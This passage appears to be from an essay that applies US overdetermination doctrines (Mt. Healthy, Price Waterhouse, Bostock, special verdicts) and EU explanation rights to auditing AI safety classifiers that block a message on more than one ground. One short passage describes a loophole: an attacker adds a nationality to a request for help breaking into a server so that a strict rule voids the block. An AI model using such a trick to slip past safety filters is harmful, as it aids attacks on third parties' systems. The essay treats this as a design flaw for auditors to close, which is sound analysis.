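Employment law deals with overdetermination more directly. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher, Doyle. The superintendent's letter gave two reasons, that Doyle had told a radio station about a proposed dress code for teachers and that he had made obscene gestures at students. The First Amendment protected the call to the radio station as free speech. The lower courts ordered the board to rehire Doyle because the call had played a substantial part in its decision.

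In Mt. Healthy v. Doyle (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher, partly because he had called a radio station. The Supreme Court held that the lower courts, which had ruled for Doyle, should also have considered whether the board had a defense. Doyle had to show that the call, which was constitutionally protected, was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The board could then defend itself by showing that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without the call. Without this defense, a teacher with a poor record could end up better off for having made a protected call.

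A strict version of the *Stromberg* rule would create a similar loophole for attackers. Someone who wanted help breaking into a server could add the nationality to the request and have the block declared void. The loophole is much smaller if the provider is allowed to recheck the message without the nationality rule before answering.

In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the two-step approach to sex discrimination. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, which put her candidacy on hold. Many partners complained that she was harsh with staff, and the trial judge accepted that this concern was genuine. But some of their comments rested on stereotypes, such as the advice that she take "a course at charm school".

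The firm argued that Hopkins had to prove that sex had changed the outcome. The four justices of the plurality rejected this with the example of two forces pushing an object, each strong enough to move it alone. Under the firm's but-for test, neither force caused the movement, a result the justices thought plainly wrong. They held that a decision can be "because of" sex even if other reasons would have led to the same result.

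Courts let an employer avoid liability by proving that a legitimate reason motivated it at the time and was enough on its own to produce the same decision. A provider could not defend the block on message A by pointing out afterwards that the message sought help with an attack, if the filter had no rule about attacks. The provider would have to show that rule H existed, matched the message and was sufficient to block it.

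The plurality put this burden on the employer partly because an employer who acts on a forbidden motive creates the risk that nobody can separate the motives later. Justice O'Connor, who agreed with the result, thought the law did require but-for causation, but that an employer should have to disprove it once direct evidence showed substantial reliance on a forbidden ground. The case for shifting the burden is even stronger with a safety classifier, because only the provider can switch off the nationality rule and run the message again.

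When the parties dispute which single reason was the real one, courts follow a different procedure. The burden then stays on the employee throughout, according to the Justice Department's brief in *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa*. The two kinds of case differ much as a false refusal notice differs from an incomplete one. An auditor often can't tell whether a notice is false or incomplete until the tests are finished, and *Price Waterhouse* likewise allows an employee to argue both kinds of case at first.

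### Liability with a limited remedy

Congress changed the *Price Waterhouse* rule in 1991. Under the amended Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, an employer breaks the law if race, sex or national origin was a motivating factor, "even though other factors also motivated the practice" (the statute, as quoted by the Eleventh Circuit). An employer that proves it would have acted the same way without that factor is still liable, but according to the Fifth Circuit's summary, a court can then grant only a declaration that the employer broke the law, an injunction, costs and lawyers' fees. The text quoted in *Grace Lewis v. YMCA* rules out damages.

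Later Supreme Court decisions require the but-for test for other claims, such as age discrimination and retaliation. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Court used it to hold that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. The Court explained that an employer can't escape liability by citing another cause, because an event can have several but-for causes. For example, a car crash may happen both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn.

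Bostock's example of two drivers doesn't address overdetermination, because the crash required both drivers' mistakes. The block on message A has no single but-for cause, so Bostock's reasoning doesn't apply to the nationality rule.

### The rules applied to message A

Each of these rules can serve as a model for an audit or an appeal process, though none governs a private company's refusal to answer a message. The table assumes a standard that allows blocking a message because it seeks help with an attack, but not because it names a nationality.

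| Rule | What the reviewer has to decide | Block on message A |
|---|---|---|
| *Stromberg* and *Yates* | could it rest on the nationality? | void, and returned for a new decision |
| Older common-law rule | is at least one ground good? | upheld |
| *Pulido* | did the nationality have substantial influence? | depends on what counts as influence |
| *Chenery* | is the stated ground valid? | depends on the notice |
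| *Mt. Healthy* and *Price Waterhouse* | has the provider proved it would have blocked the message anyway? | upheld, with no violation |
| 1991 amendment | was the nationality a motivating factor? | a violation, with a limited remedy |
| But-for test | would the message have got through without the nationality? | upheld, with no violation |

The 1991 rule fits an audit best because it separates what the provider did wrong from what the sender should receive. The sender of message A has no claim to an answer, but the provider has to remove the nationality rule. Similarly, under Darwiche and Hirth's logic, the decision is unbiased but the classifier is biased.

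If the standard allows the listed word "exploit" as a ground, the results for message B are the same. If it forbids that ground too, the block has no proper ground, and even the lenient common-law rule overturns it. The but-for test, applied to each trigger separately, would still clear the provider, even though both of its reasons were improper.

### Special verdicts and the objections to them

A jury can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving a special verdict, the legal form of an itemised verdict. The jury answers separate questions of fact, and the judge works out the result. Alternatively, the jury can give a general verdict and also answer specific questions, known as special interrogatories. Griffin asked for these so that the jury would have to say which aim of the conspiracy she had known about, but the trial judge refused. The Justice Department argued on appeal that the judge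 had no duty to use them.

Justice Blackmun agreed that Griffin's conviction should stand, but recommended that prosecutors in complex conspiracy cases use special interrogatories or separate charges. The government had argued that these would confuse the jury. Blackmun worried more about the confusion caused by a five-to-six-week trial with several defendants and 23 charges.

Judges have generally been wary of special verdicts in criminal trials. Nepveu (2003) writes in *Beyond “Guilty” or “Not Guilty”* that it is nearly a platitude to say courts disfavour them. One objection is that a jury that only answers questions never decides on guilt as a whole, so it loses the power to acquit out of mercy or conscience. Another is that a series of questions can lead jurors step by step to a conviction. In 1969 a federal appeals court overturned the convictions of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock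 and three other opponents of the Vietnam War draft, partly because the judge had put ten yes/no questions to the jury.

The first objection has little force for classifiers, because nobody needs them to disregard a policy out of mercy. The second closely resembles a problem with Delaunay's decision models, whose answers changed when questions were bundled. But an auditor can send each question in a separate request, while a court can't easily find a new jury for each question.

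Separate answers would also reveal disagreement that a general verdict hides, since some jurors may convict on one ground and the rest on another. Likewise, if two of five classifiers flag an answer for hacking and a third flags it for biology, a majority has voted to withhold the answer, but neither ground has a majority. An audit of such a system needs the reason for each vote as well as the total.

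### European rights to an explanation

European law gives people a right to reasons for some automated decisions, in addition to the Digital Services Act's rules for platforms. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted one such right in a February 2025 judgment involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the agency's automated assessment rated the customer's finances as too weak.

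The court held that EU data protection law entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

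The suggestion about different data works well when one fact decided the outcome. But an explanation that changes one fact at a time fails in the same way as the but-for test when several facts could each have decided it. The sender of message A would learn, correctly, that a different nationality would have made no difference.

The right is also limited to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a chat message will rarely qualify, but suspending an account that someone needs for work might.

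Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A company could arguably meet this duty by naming the strongest ground and omitting a weaker one that was also sufficient. The Act as adopted applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, but those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86.

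### A classifier can be run again

Courts can't give the same jury the same case again with one ground removed, so they rely on presumptions and burdens of proof. Juries also deliberate in private, and American rules of evidence largely prevent jurors from testifying about what they discussed.

In *Stromberg*, the Court found it impossible to say which clause had produced the conviction. An auditor with access to a classifier can often find out which trigger produced a decision by running the same message thousands of times, with and without each suspected trigger. The auditor should do this before presuming anything.

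However, auditors can lose access to the classifier version that made a decision. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers several times within months of the launch, so a test in September could not show why a request had failed in June. If the provider has kept neither the old version nor a record of its scores, an auditor is in almost the same position as an appeal court reviewing an unexplained verdict, and needs a rule about who bears the uncertainty. The provider should usually bear it, because only the provider could have kept the evidence.

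A classifier's decision is also much easier to repeat than a trial. A new trial takes months and witnesses may be gone, which is a good reason to leave a conviction alone if an error made no difference. A provider can void the block on message A, switch off the nationality rule and run the message again within seconds. Rule H will then block it again on a proper ground.

A verdict also applies to one defendant, while a classifier applies the same rules to every message it receives. *Price Waterhouse* notes that the liability stage of lawsuits over a general pattern of discrimination often focuses on that pattern instead of on individual decisions. An audit is closer to such a lawsuit than to Hopkins's case. Even if the nationality rule changed nothing for message A, the auditor must still find out how many harmless messages the rule blocks.
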